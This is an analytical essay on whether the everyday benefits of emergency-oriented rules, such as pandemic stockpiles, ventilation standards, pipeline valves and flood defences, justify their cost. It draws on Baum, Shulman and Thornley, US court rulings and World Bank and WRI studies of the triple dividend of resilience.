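# Ordinary-Times Benefits as a Justification for Regulating Catastrophic Risks

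## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Some government rules guard against disasters that may not come for decades, or ever. Many of these rules cost money every year and have no visible benefit until the disaster happens. Others also reduce everyday illness or catch small accidents in the meantime. One argument in the study of catastrophic risk is that these everyday benefits can make such a rule worth its cost even if the disaster is unlikely, and that they help the rule keep political support in years without a disaster. Baum (2015) gave an early and systematic version of this argument in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*.

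British influenza policy has an example of each kind of measure. Between 2006–07 and 2012–13 the Department of Health spent £424 million on nearly 40 million units of the antiviral drug Tamiflu to stockpile for a pandemic. According to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), patients had used 2.4 million units by 2012–13, most of them in the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10, and the Department had written off 10 million, including 6.5 million because of poor NHS storage records. Some waste is unavoidable, since pandemics are far apart and drugs expire. Stockpiles can also be lost to storage failures. *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (Duggan and Morrison, 2026) reports that Canada's loss came a year after another freezer failure had cost its emergency stockpile $20 million.

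Better ventilation removes airborne virus from rooms, both in a pandemic and in an ordinary flu season. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Infection resilient environments* (2022) estimates that seasonal flu costs the UK about £8 billion a year, and that seasonal and pandemic flu together would cost £23 billion a year if a severe pandemic struck within the next 60 years. Ventilation would save only part of these illness costs, but cleaner air also reduces asthma and exposure to indoor pollutants.

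Ventilation has larger everyday benefits than the drug stockpile, but the two British reviews do not show that it is better value. The National Audit Office thought the stockpile, which has almost no everyday benefit, was probably worth its cost even on cautious assumptions about how well Tamiflu works. The National Engineering Policy Centre found that in most buildings the economic and health benefits alone would not justify major ventilation works, and it looked instead to cheap improvements and to refits that owners were already planning. A large everyday benefit is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a measure to pass a cost test.

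### The terms

A *catastrophic risk* is a small yearly chance of a single event with very large losses, such as mass deaths or damage in the billions of dollars. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, did not count smoking as a catastrophe, although it killed some 400,000 Americans a year when they wrote, because that toll adds up from separate individual risks. A natural disaster that killed as many would be a monumental catastrophe. They point to two features that make catastrophic risks awkward for policy. The losses tend to be fat-tailed, meaning that when a catastrophe happens it may be an extreme outlier. Each kind of catastrophe is also rare, so a society has little or no experience from which to estimate its probability.

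*Emergency-oriented regulation* means a rule whose main stated purpose is to prevent, detect or limit a catastrophe. A ventilation standard written for comfort does not count, even if it would slow a pandemic. A stockpile is a public purchase rather than a regulation, but the same reasoning about costs and benefits applies to it.

The *catastrophe benefit* of a rule is the expected loss it avoids by making a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Suppose a disaster would cost £100 billion, and a rule lowers its yearly chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The catastrophe benefit is 0.5% of £100 billion, or £500 million a year. The rule provides this benefit even in years without a disaster, when nobody notices it.

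An *ordinary-times benefit* is a benefit that a rule brings in years when no catastrophe occurs and none would have occurred without the rule. If a year was quiet because the rule stopped a pandemic, the lives saved count towards the rule's catastrophe benefit instead.

Policy analysts also use a wider term, *co-benefit*, for any benefit other than the one a measure aims at. For example, a bunker built to protect people from nuclear attack might also shelter them after an asteroid impact. That is a co-benefit but not an ordinary-times benefit, because the bunker would still be empty in ordinary times.

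### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. An emergency-oriented rule imposes costs every year, while the catastrophe it addresses is unlikely in any one year and its probability is hard to estimate.
2. Some of these rules also produce ordinary-times benefits that would not exist without them.
3. People can observe and measure those benefits, which have value even for someone who thinks the catastrophe will never happen.
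4. For some rules, the ordinary-times benefits cover the whole cost, or so much of it that a small catastrophe benefit makes up the rest.
5. Such a rule is therefore worth having even if the catastrophe is unlikely. This is the conclusion about justification.
6. Voters, officials and companies support rules whose benefits they can see, and they lose interest in rules whose only product is an event that fails to happen.
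7. Such a rule will therefore win support and keep it. This is the conclusion about politics.

The conclusion about justification is mostly arithmetic once the figures are known. The more of the rule's cost the everyday benefits cover, the smaller the chance of catastrophe needed for the rule to break even. Getting the figures is the hard part, especially for step 2, because a benefit that companies or building owners would have produced anyway doesn't count as a benefit of the rule. The conclusion about politics depends on step 6, a claim about how people behave, and the evidence for it has to come from elections, budgets and the histories of actual rules.

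Either conclusion can hold without the other. A ventilation standard might save far more than it costs and still fail politically, because the savings are spread thinly across millions of people who never learn which infections they avoided, while landlords pay for the upgrades. Climate policy is a real example of good analysis without political effect. Baum notes that economists have worked for decades on the optimal carbon tax, and that most of the world had no carbon tax during that time.

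Concern for public support can also lead a government to buy more protection than the estimated health benefits would suggest. The British department's business case indicated that enough antivirals for half the population would do little more good than enough for a quarter, provided that doctors could reach the most vulnerable people first. The department chose to cover half, partly because it doubted that doctors could do this in practice. The National Audit Office records that the department also wanted to maintain public confidence by having drugs for everyone who might fall ill. The auditors considered any level in that range cost-effective, but public confidence would have been a reason to buy the extra drugs even if they had added nothing to health.

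### Baum's search for other motives

Many scholars of extreme risk rely on what Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, calls the far future argument, which holds that people should prevent global catastrophes because these could damage human civilization for thousands, millions or billions of years. Baum accepts the argument, but most people seem unmoved by it, so he asks how much efforts to prevent catastrophes need to rely on it. One study he cites found that people discount lives saved 20 years from now at 25% a year, and lives saved a century from now at 8%. Compounded, those rates make one life today worth about 87 lives in 20 years, or about 2,200 in a hundred. He concedes that no study had directly tested attitudes to the far future argument.

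Baum proposes two other motives. The first is that most of the catastrophes on his list could happen soon, so reducing the risk protects people now alive. The legal scholar Richard Posner had already argued in 2004 that some measures against human extinction are worth taking even if only the present generation and the next one count. Baum also wants to appeal to people who care only about their own communities or themselves, so the second motive is co-benefits, an idea he borrows from climate policy. He combines it with "mainstreaming", a practice from disaster management in which planners fit protective measures into existing goals and procedures. A coastal town, for instance, can deal with storm surge as part of its general urban planning.

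Only the second motive, wanting the co-benefits, supports the argument from ordinary-times benefits, because someone can want them even while thinking the danger is imaginary. A person moved by timing still has to believe that the catastrophe is likely enough to worry about, since the early benefit they gain is still protection against it.

Baum then examines eight groups of threats. For each, he considers when the catastrophe could occur, what else people would gain from acting against it, and which measures require so much sacrifice that perhaps only benefits to the far future could justify them.

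| Threat | When it could occur | Other gains from acting | Measures that may need a far-future case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Near or far future | Lower energy bills, healthier diets, less commuting | A high carbon tax; rebuilding world industry without fossil fuels |
| Emerging technologies, including AI and biotechnology | Near future only | Control of other technologies' risks; safe AI that helps with social problems | Giving up the technologies |
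| Large-scale violence | Near or far future | Economic growth; fewer small conflicts | Immediate nuclear disarmament, if it led to more small wars |
| Pandemics | Near or far future | Better public health in general | Blockading island countries at the first alert, or permanently |
| Natural disasters | Near or far future | Protection in smaller disasters | Drilling to draw heat from supervolcanoes; advanced refuges |
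| Physics experiments | Near future only | Money saved by not running them | None that he knows of |
| Contact with extraterrestrials | Near or far future | Scientific value of keeping other worlds uncontaminated; public interest | None that he knows of |
| Unknown threats | Near or far future | Protection against known risks | A capsule of useful objects sent into space, to return in the far future |

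Baum's clearest example is pandemics. Experts disagree about how deadly a pandemic could be, but Baum considers that dispute largely irrelevant to the decision because the same public health system responds to outbreaks of every size. The possibility of a catastrophic pandemic strengthens the case for improving the system, but the case does not depend on it. Similarly, food stockpiles would help after an asteroid strike and also after many lesser disasters. A stockpile's everyday value depends a good deal on how many kinds of problems its contents can relieve, and much of what governments hold for emergencies is more specialized than food. The US Strategic National Stockpile, for example, gives priority to specialized countermeasures, many of which are not readily available through commercial supply chains, according to *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026), an article from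 ASPR, the federal preparedness agency.

Other entries are weaker. The only gain from cancelling a physics experiment is the money saved, and Baum admits that people who value the research would dispute that this is a gain. For large-scale violence, he reasonably counts economic growth as a benefit of peace, but peace is an outcome, not a measure that a legislature can adopt.

Baum concludes that a large part of the total risk, "probably a large majority", can be reduced without any appeal to the far future. His survey cannot establish a proportion like that. He finds measures with co-benefits in every group, but he does not estimate how large the co-benefits are, what the measures cost, or how much of each risk they would remove. He lists such quantitative work among the priorities for later research. His conclusion also combines both motives, so it is only weak evidence of how much risk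 could be reduced through co-benefits alone.

The argument does not support most of the measures in the last column of the table, because they take away things that people value in ordinary times. Abandoning a technology means forgoing the cures or other advances it might have brought, and a permanent blockade ends normal travel and trade. A government that chose its policies by their everyday benefits would never adopt these measures, however much they reduced the risk. Baum hopes that the easier measures will be enough, and he advises starting with them. But he leaves open that some measures requiring such sacrifices may be necessary, and for those he relies on the far future argument.

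A third argument relies on neither the far future nor co-benefits. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite Baum as a precedent, then argue from how preventing catastrophes would benefit people alive today. They describe a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. On deliberately low assumptions, they value the American lives it would save, on average, at $646 billion. The calculation depends on their judgement that the programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. They call that a low bar, and it may well be one, but nobody can measure the reduction. Legislators who don't believe the figure have little reason to accept the result, though everyday benefits might persuade them.

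Emerging technologies such as AI are a harder case than pandemics because no long-established system already deals with their failures at every scale. Baum suggests that concern about other technologies can motivate general technology regulation, to which governments can then add rules against the extreme risks. Two requirements for AI developers are a good test of that idea. *Incident reporting* is a duty or a voluntary scheme to tell an authority about harmful events or near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). In a *third-party audit*, an independent body examines a company's conduct or controls against stated criteria. People propose both for AI as protection against catastrophe, but other industries use them for everyday harm. Hospitals report medication errors, for example, and outside inspectors check factories for ordinary safety faults. Researchers can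 use those industries' records to judge what the practices achieve in a normal year. How much of that would carry over to AI depends on how legislators define the duties, since a law that required reports only of mass-casualty events would produce no reports in most years.

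## How ordinary benefits change the cost-benefit calculation

A rule against a catastrophe pays for itself if its everyday benefits and the expected losses it avoids together exceed its cost. For an average year, its net value N is

N = B + p·r·L − C

Here B is the rule's ordinary-times benefit and C is its cost, including everyday harms such as delay. Without the rule, the catastrophe would have probability p of happening that year, and L is the loss if it does. The rule removes a share r of that risk, so the catastrophe benefit is p·r·L. Since catastrophic losses are fat-tailed, L has to be an average over outcomes from bad to extreme.

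The *break-even probability*, p*, is the yearly chance of catastrophe above which the rule's total benefits exceed its costs. Setting N to zero gives p·r·L = C − B, and dividing both sides by r·L gives

p* = (C − B) / (r·L)

A dollar of everyday benefit therefore has the same effect as a dollar off the cost.

Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and removes 1% of the risk of a $500 billion catastrophe, so r·L is $5 billion. With no everyday benefits, the rule breaks even if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2%, or about one in 50 years. Everyday benefits of $70 million a year lower that to 0.6%, or about one in 170 years. Someone who expects one such catastrophe a century would therefore accept the rule only if the everyday benefits were counted. Once those benefits reach $100 million a year, the rule pays for itself even if the catastrophe is impossible.

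| Ordinary-times benefit a year | Break-even chance if the rule removes 1% of the risk | Break-even chance if it removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% |
| $20 million | 1.6% | 16% |
| $70 million | 0.6% | 6% |
| $100 million or more | 0 | 0 |

The last column is included because r, the share of a catastrophe's risk that the rule removes, is uncertain too. Nobody can observe r, and if its true value is a tenth of the estimate, the break-even chance is ten times higher. Such errors make no difference only in the bottom row, where everyday benefits cover the rule's full cost. When everyday benefits cover nearly all of the cost, the break-even chance stays low even if r is overestimated. With everyday benefits of $95 million, it is 0.1% on the first estimate of r and 1% on the second. All of these figures assume that the rule stays in force. If legislators repeal it after ten years without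 a catastrophe, it will not reduce the risk in later years.

### Benefits that would have come anyway

B should include only the benefits that the rule causes, a condition known as *additionality*. Suppose companies would have produced $50 million of the $70 million without any rule, perhaps because their insurers asked for the same precautions. The rule's everyday benefit is then $20 million, and the break-even chance rises from 0.6% to 1.6%, most of the way back to its level with no everyday benefit.

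Costs need the same correction, because companies already pay for the precautions they take voluntarily. If those precautions cost $30 million a year, the rule adds only $70 million, and the break-even chance is 1%. An analyst who corrects only the benefits or only the costs will make the rule look much worse or much better than it is.

A regulator can also be wrong about what companies already do. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) has to show that the benefits of each standard justify its costs. In 2022 it ordered immediate repairs to certain corroded pipes and estimated that this would add no cost, because an industry standard already required the repairs. In *Interstate Natural Gas Association of America v. PHMSA*, Judge Pan (2024) pointed out for the federal appeals court in Washington that the industry standard covered only pipes welded with low-frequency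 current, while the new rule also covered high-frequency welds. The court struck down that part of the rule. If the agency had been right about the cost, it could have claimed little benefit, since operators would already have been making the repairs.

### Splitting the rule in two

The strongest objection to counting ordinary benefits in favour of an emergency rule is that a regulator could often adopt only the part of the rule that produces those benefits and leave out the rest. Better data could settle most disputes about additionality, but this objection is stronger because it would remain even if everyone agreed on every figure.

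Suppose that a version without the emergency provisions costs $40 million a year, yields $65 million and removes none of the catastrophe risk. Its net benefit is $25 million a year. Adding the emergency provisions costs another $60 million a year but brings only $5 million more in ordinary benefits. To be worth adding, they must prevent at least $55 million a year in expected catastrophe losses, which requires a yearly chance of catastrophe of at least 1.1% rather than 0.6%.

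If the true chance is 0.8%, the full rule has a net value of $10 million, so a regulator who compared it only with having no rule would adopt it. But the slimmer rule would be worth $15 million more. Nearly all the everyday benefits that made the full rule look good come from provisions that do nothing about catastrophe, and those benefits would be just as large without the other provisions.

The remedy is to compare a rule with the best available alternative. If that alternative has a net value of A, the formula becomes p* = (C − B + A) / (r·L), where A is zero if the best alternative is no rule. The objection is strongest where everyday benefits are large and easy to obtain separately, which is also where the argument from ordinary benefits looks most attractive.

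One reply is that the everyday and emergency provisions may share fixed costs. If both need the same inspectors and data systems, at $30 million a year, the emergency provisions would cost $90 million on their own and break even at 1.7%. Added to an everyday rule that already pays for the inspectors and data systems, they would cost $60 million and break even at 1.1%. The everyday provisions would then make protection against catastrophe cheaper, even though their benefits do not count towards justifying it. If the shared costs were larger, the everyday rule alone might not be worth having. If it cost $80 million and still yielded $65 million, the best alternative to the full rule would be no rule, and the full rule's break-even chance would return to 0.6%.

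In other cases no slimmer version exists. The same ventilation fan, for example, protects against both seasonal flu and a pandemic virus. But a building owner can choose the fan's size, and if the extra capacity of a larger fan would matter only in a pandemic, the objection applies to that extra capacity.

American courts have not settled how finely a regulator must divide a rule when weighing its costs and benefits. In the pipeline case, the agency argued that it could weigh related, mutually reinforcing provisions together. Pan left the question open because the agency had not calculated the cost of the disputed standard for cracked pipes. The court refused, though, to separate another set of provisions. These let operators postpone repairing a dented pipe if an engineering analysis showed it to be safe, but required them to re-inspect the dent within a fifth of its expected life. The industry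 wanted to remove only the one-fifth requirement. The court agreed with the agency that the rest of the prescribed analysis had to be removed too.

### Justifications that need no everyday benefit

Shulman and Thornley justify their ten-year programme solely by its catastrophe benefit. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. They assume the programme would reduce the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is about 5% of the total.

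The catastrophe would kill at least five billion people out of a population of fewer than nine billion, so the programme lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The calculation then treats the whole benefit as arriving ten years later and discounts it at 7% a year, which gives $646 billion, compared with a cost of under $400 billion.

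The programme would still break even if it lowered the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points. If it lowered the risk by 0.01 points, the benefit would be about $65 billion, far less than the programme's cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

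Their argument about smaller pandemics is better supported, because an observed frequency, even one based on very few events, is better evidence than a forecast of something unprecedented. They take $16 trillion as the cost of COVID-19 to the United States and assume one pandemic of that size a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. The size of the reduction is still a judgement, and the benefit is not an ordinary-times benefit, because it appears only when a pandemic would otherwise have struck.

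The unbundling objection applies to this programme too, because the programme as a whole can pass the cost-benefit test while some of its items fail. The listed items total about $320 billion, including $122 billion for a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater.

Some scholars would act without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends a *maximin* strategy for such cases: choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tokson applies it to AI and argues that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures for the risks.

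Strict maximin gives odd results in the illustrative example. If the rule makes the $500 billion catastrophe 1% less likely, the worst outcome is still that catastrophe, plus the rule's net cost, so the rule fails the maximin test. If the rule instead makes the catastrophe 1% less damaging, the worst loss falls by $5 billion, and the rule passes at a net cost of up to almost $5 billion a year. This is true even if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is one in a million, which would make the expected saving only $5,000 a year.

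Tokson's version is more moderate. It applies only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", and Tokson allows that policymakers might reject a rule if the innovation it impeded was likely to be worth more than the harm it prevented. These limits are sensible, but applying them again requires rough probabilities. Tokson relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The median answer in the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite was 5%, and they warn that small changes in question wording had shifted answers implausibly in an earlier survey.

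If a rule's everyday benefits cover its whole cost, legislators can justify it without accepting an estimate of how far the risk will fall or agreeing to base the decision on the worst case. Tokson was replying to the publication *AI Snake Oil*, where computer scientists object to limiting freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A rule justified by its everyday benefits alone could satisfy even them, because the case for it does not depend on any belief about catastrophe. When the everyday benefits cover only part of the cost, someone still has to estimate the risk, though a rougher estimate may do. However, the argument requires evidence that the rule causes the everyday benefits and that no cheaper rule would bring them. The size of these benefits also varies greatly from one measure to another.

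### Whether American agencies may count co-benefits

Even when a benefit is real, its use in the legal case for a regulation may be open to doubt. In the United States the dispute has centred on air pollution, where controls on one substance often reduce others. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued standards for mercury and other toxic emissions from coal- and oil-fired power plants. *Agency Use of Indirect Benefits to Justify Regulation* (Eichner, 2024) reports that the agency expected costs of $9.6 billion a year and benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion. More than 99% of the quantified benefits came from cuts in fine particles and sulphur dioxide, which the rule did not target. The quantified benefits of cutting toxic emissions would not have covered the cost on their own.

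The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) because the agency had not considered cost when it first decided to regulate. The Court left open whether the agency could count co-benefits. At oral argument, Chief Justice Roberts had suggested that such a disproportionate side benefit might be a "red flag" that the agency was avoiding the different limits Congress had placed on its programme for particles. His concern is close to the unbundling objection that if most of the benefit comes from cleaner air in general, the agency could regulate particles directly.

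That reply works only if direct regulation is available. The EPA tightened its particle standard in 2024 but has since asked a court to strike down the tighter limit, according to National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026).

Lower courts have disagreed about whether agencies can rely on co-benefits to justify a rule. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided that when the EPA set a limit on one hazardous pollutant, it could count the resulting reductions in others. In 2020 a federal court in Wyoming struck down an Interior Department rule on gas leaks from wells. The rule's benefits exceeded its costs only if the department counted the effect on the climate. The judge held that co-benefits could not be a rule's main justification, particularly when they lay outside the agency's statutory authority.

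Eichner argues that agencies should normally be free to count co-benefits, and points out that courts already make them count unintended harms. One court faulted the EPA for ignoring the possible dangers of asbestos-free brakes when it banned asbestos. Counting such harms but not the corresponding benefits would be inconsistent. This argument is economically sound, since N is supposed to include every effect of the rule. But a complete count shows only that a rule is better than no rule, so it does not address Roberts's suspicion that a more direct rule might achieve the same benefits.

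Counting co-benefits matters more if courts require a rule's benefits to exceed its costs. Eichner wrote in 2024 that courts had not gone that far. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, see courts moving steadily towards this requirement, and cite decisions from 2023 onwards that threw out rules whose benefits bore no reasonable relation to their costs. Both served in the White House office that reviews regulations and acknowledge that this may bias them. If they are right, judges who exclude co-benefits could strike down a rule whose benefits exceed its costs only when co-benefits are included.

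White House guidance has favoured counting co-benefits since before the courts began arguing about it. The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4, issued in 2003, instructs agencies to consider "any important ancillary benefits and countervailing risks". In December 2020 the EPA adopted a rule requiring it to present co-benefits separately in its clean-air analyses, but it revoked the rule in 2021. The Biden administration completed a new version of the circular in November 2023, and the Trump administration withdrew it in early 2025, as Robinson records in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to most final rules only from 1 January 2025, so it governed them for only a few weeks. Its withdrawal left agencies with the 2003 text, which still tells them to consider indirect effects.

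The EPA tightened its mercury standards in 2024 but repealed the main changes in February 2026. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) compares the agency's analyses of the two rules, both of which cover 2028 to 2037. In 2024 the agency estimated compliance costs of $790 million, health benefits of $260 million and climate benefits of $130 million. Even with co-benefits included, the priced benefits were about half the cost, and the case for the tighter standards depended partly on reductions in mercury and toxic metals that the agency had not priced. In 2026 the agency put no money value on health or climate effects, citing uncertainty as one reason.

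EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) estimates that the repeal will save $670 million at a 3% discount rate, or $490 million at 7%. It puts no money value on the lost health benefits, which has the same effect on the total as valuing them at zero. Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to give a range of values rather than omit it.

The repeal also raises the problem of additionality. Opponents pointed to the agency's own finding that 93% of the industry already met the 2024 particle limit. Only the remaining plants would have had to make changes, so most of the limit's extra costs and benefits would have come from them. The limit could also have kept the other plants from exceeding it later, but that benefit would be hard to measure.

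Environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in March 2026. National Law Review reported that the court had received no significant arguments on the merits by late June, and it described rules that rest mainly on co-benefits as more vulnerable in the meantime. A legislature can reduce this risk for an emergency rule by naming the rule's everyday benefits in the statute, so that they are no longer incidental to its purpose.

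### Rare accidents under a compulsory test

For pipelines, Congress did name the benefits that count. The pipeline safety agency may weigh safety and environmental benefits, but it can issue a standard only after "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. Gosman (2018), in *Justifying Safety*, traces this requirement to a 1994 gas pipeline explosion in Edison, New Jersey, that left a crater 60 feet deep and destroyed the homes of about 300 people. Members of Congress from the area proposed requiring shut-off valves that close automatically or by remote control. The pipeline industry backed a cost-benefit test instead, and Congress enacted a version of it in 1996. Gosman found no other federal safety or environmental statute with a mandatory test of this kind.

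Pipeline accidents killed an average of 15 people a year from 1997 to 2016, so a new rule can prevent few deaths in a typical year, although a single explosion in a city could be far worse. According to Gosman, the agency has struggled to defend the benefits of preventing such accidents. When a working group from government and industry did a trial analysis of a national pipeline map, it overstated the costs and could not reliably quantify the benefits, so the cheaper, voluntary option appeared better.

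About half of the 61 standards that the agency issued after the reform cost the industry little or saved it money. In the areas where an accident would do the most harm, the agency largely left operators to identify and manage their own risks. The overall rate of significant accidents fell slowly, but it stayed level or rose in those areas.

The test is probably only part of the explanation. The agency had been ranking safety measures by cost and risk since 1993, and federal accident investigators had criticized it before 1996 for rejecting safety rules because of their cost. Gosman notes that nobody can measure the reform's full effect on efficiency without data on costs and benefits, which the agency has struggled to obtain. Still, a compulsory test makes missing data a bigger problem, because it is hard to defend an unquantified benefit against an expense that companies can document.

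The shut-off valves show how long this can take. In 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people, and the operator took 95 minutes to stop the gas. Investigators found that automatic or remote-controlled valves could have reduced the damage. In 2011 Congress told the agency to require them on new long-distance pipelines where appropriate, and the agency did so in 2022, 27 years after the Edison bills. Its rule also covered some of the gathering lines that collect oil and gas from wells.

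The appeals court struck down that extension the following year. Judge Ginsburg explained in *GPA Midstream Association v. United States Department of Transportation* (2023) that the agency had proposed the rule without any analysis of gathering lines and then justified it with data from long-distance pipelines. The agency had written that it was "not able to quantify the benefits" because it had no detailed forecast of the accidents that the valves would prevent. It would not have needed that forecast to calculate how many ruptures a year the valves would have to contain to cover their cost, and readers could have judged whether that break-even figure was plausible. But the agency had no cost data specific to gathering lines, so it could not have calculated a reliable figure for them.

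## Disaster measures that pay off without a disaster

A shut-off valve does nothing for the public until a pipe ruptures, so the case for it depends on forecasts of accidents. Flood banks, storm shelters and weather services can also be useful in ordinary times. In 2015, the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, and the World Bank introduced a framework called the *triple dividend of resilience* for counting that everyday value. They wanted to persuade finance ministries that money spent on preparing for disasters isn't wasted if no disaster comes.

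*Unlocking the 'Triple Dividend' of Resilience* (Tanner and Rentschler, 2015) divides the return on spending to reduce disaster risk into three parts. Avoided losses are the deaths and damage a measure prevents when a disaster strikes. The development dividend is the extra saving, investment and hiring that people do because they are less afraid of a disaster. Co-benefits are whatever else the measure provides, such as a road along the top of a flood bank.

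The development dividend and the co-benefits come even in years without a disaster, so they are ordinary-times benefits. Avoided losses are harder to classify. Avner and Hallegatte report in the World Bank's *The Triple Dividend* that rainy-season flooding in Kinshasa costs $1.2 million a day in commuters' lost time. Better drains would reduce that cost even in years without a catastrophe. The saving is an avoided loss in the triple dividend framework, but an ordinary-times benefit for a rule aimed at catastrophes. A study that treats every avoided loss as a disaster benefit will therefore understate what some measures are worth without a catastrophe.

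### How fear of disaster holds back investment

The development dividend depends on what economists call background risk, the possibility that a disaster will wipe out whatever people build or save. *The Triple Dividend of Resilience* (Tanner, Surminski and colleagues, 2016) cites research in Zimbabwe which found that farmers exposed to risk had, on average, half as much capital as those who were not. About two-thirds of the gap came from caution beforehand rather than from losses. In Mexico, a scheme that insured small farmers against drought raised maize yields by an average of 6%, as farmers spent more on tools and fertiliser.

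Unlike the co-benefits, the development dividend requires people to believe in the danger. Farmers know drought from experience, but a flood that comes once in 500 years may not affect anyone's plans, and protection against it would then free up no investment.

Tanner and colleagues call this dividend the biggest knowledge gap of the three and suggest using land prices as a simple measure of it. The World Bank reports that flood-prone properties in Dar es Salaam sell at a 30% discount, presumably largely because buyers expect flood damage. An analyst who adds the damage a flood defence prevents to the rise in land prices that follows its construction would therefore count much of the same benefit twice.

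The development dividend can also make a catastrophe worse. In the Mexican state of Tabasco, new flood defences helped avoid $3 billion of damage in 2010. Oil companies that had been leaving continued to invest, and developers built housing on land that used to flood. That housing counts as a benefit, but it also increases the loss if a flood ever overwhelms the defences. A report from a Mexican research college suggests that the scheme increased flooding elsewhere in the state, mainly in rural areas, by channelling water away from the capital.

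### Embankments, roads and fish

Co-benefits are easier to see. In Bangladesh, flood embankments carry tracks for rickshaws and motorcycles. The 11 dams that protect St Petersburg from storm surges carry about 25 km of six-lane highway. Traffic can use these structures when there is no flood. If the city would have built a road anyway, though, the dams' co-benefit is only the money saved by building one structure instead of two.

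Tanner and colleagues also describe a project in Laos that repaired five floodgates for about $218,000. The World Bank estimated that the gates would bring $66,000 a year in flood protection for crops and $18,000 a year in extra fish, partly because they regulate the water all year round. Over the project's assumed life of 15 years, at a 7% discount rate and ignoring upkeep, the fish are worth about $164,000, or three-quarters of the cost. Flood protection is worth about $600,000 on the same basis, but the project needs only $54,000 of that to break even, so the repairs would still be worthwhile if the flood estimate were ten times too high.

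### The World Resources Institute's estimates

The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington that wants more spending on climate adaptation, has tried to find out how common such results are. In *The Triple Dividend of Building Climate Resilience*, Heubaum, Brandon and colleagues (2022) found that the benefits that don't depend on a disaster are often larger than the avoided losses. In their case studies of coastal flooding and drought, economic development accounted for more than half of all benefits. In urban drainage projects that used wetlands and other natural features, more than half of the benefits were social and environmental. But few projects had complete figures.

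A much larger successor study, *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation* (Brandon, Kratzer and colleagues, 2025), assembled the economic appraisals of 320 projects in 12 countries. Each appraisal forecasts what will happen with and without the project, puts a money value on the difference and compares it with the cost. The projects cost $133 billion, and WRI expects them to bring $1.4 trillion in benefits over ten years, or more than $10.50 for every dollar. The average return is 27% a year, ranging from 19% for water projects to 78% for health, where the money value of avoided deaths and illness is very high.

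According to WRI's press release (2025), more than half of the benefits don't depend on a disaster. WRI's article on the study puts the share at over 65%.

The 27% return and the $10.50 benefit per dollar are hard to reconcile. A project that costs $1 and brings equal benefits each year for ten years, at a return of 27%, yields a total of about $3. To yield $10.50 at roughly that return, the whole benefit would have to arrive at the end of the tenth year. A few very large projects with unusually high returns could also explain the difference, since the 27% is an average across projects and the $10.50 comes from adding them together. *The macroeconomic case for investing in climate adaptation* (Rising, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) puts the median benefit at about $4 for every dollar, based on 15 studies. This figure is safer to quote and still represents a good return.

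All 320 projects had already won approval from a development bank or an international climate fund. Proposals with poor forecasts were less likely to be approved, so the sample probably makes adaptation in general look better than it is. Rising and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by comparing leading projects with estimates for countries' whole adaptation needs. They found no significant difference, but they warn that the broader estimates may include data from leading projects, in which case a difference would have been very hard to detect.

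The benefits are also forecasts, and Brandon and colleagues acknowledge that public data on actual results are incomplete. Where evaluators have reassessed projects, the returns have held up fairly well. A Pacific early-warning programme had a forecast return of 19% and a return of 14.9% at completion, though the later figure covers only the benefits that evaluators could quantify directly. A project to strengthen coastal embankments in Bangladesh returned 26% at completion, but that figure still depends on a model of the floods the embankments would hold back over their lifetime.

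Estimated returns depend a good deal on what the analyst includes. The forecast return on a Vietnamese project to restore mangroves and coastal forests is 57% with the carbon the trees absorb and 28% without it. WRI thinks its totals are too low because only 8% of the appraisals priced every kind of benefit. But the totals also leave out unpriced costs. An appraisal can easily overlook costs like the floods that Tabasco's defences may have sent into the countryside.

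Most of this research comes from people who want more money for adaptation. A World Bank disaster fund paid for the original triple dividend work. Interest from the G20 and the Brazilian government prompted the 2025 study, and the Gates Foundation paid for the work by Rising and colleagues as part of an effort that also involved WRI. The US government's aid agency, also an interested party, sponsored a more sceptical review, *The Economics of Climate Adaptation*. In it, Josephson, Guerra Su and colleagues (2024) judged many of the field's estimates useful for broad advocacy but not rigorous enough for investment decisions, especially local ones.

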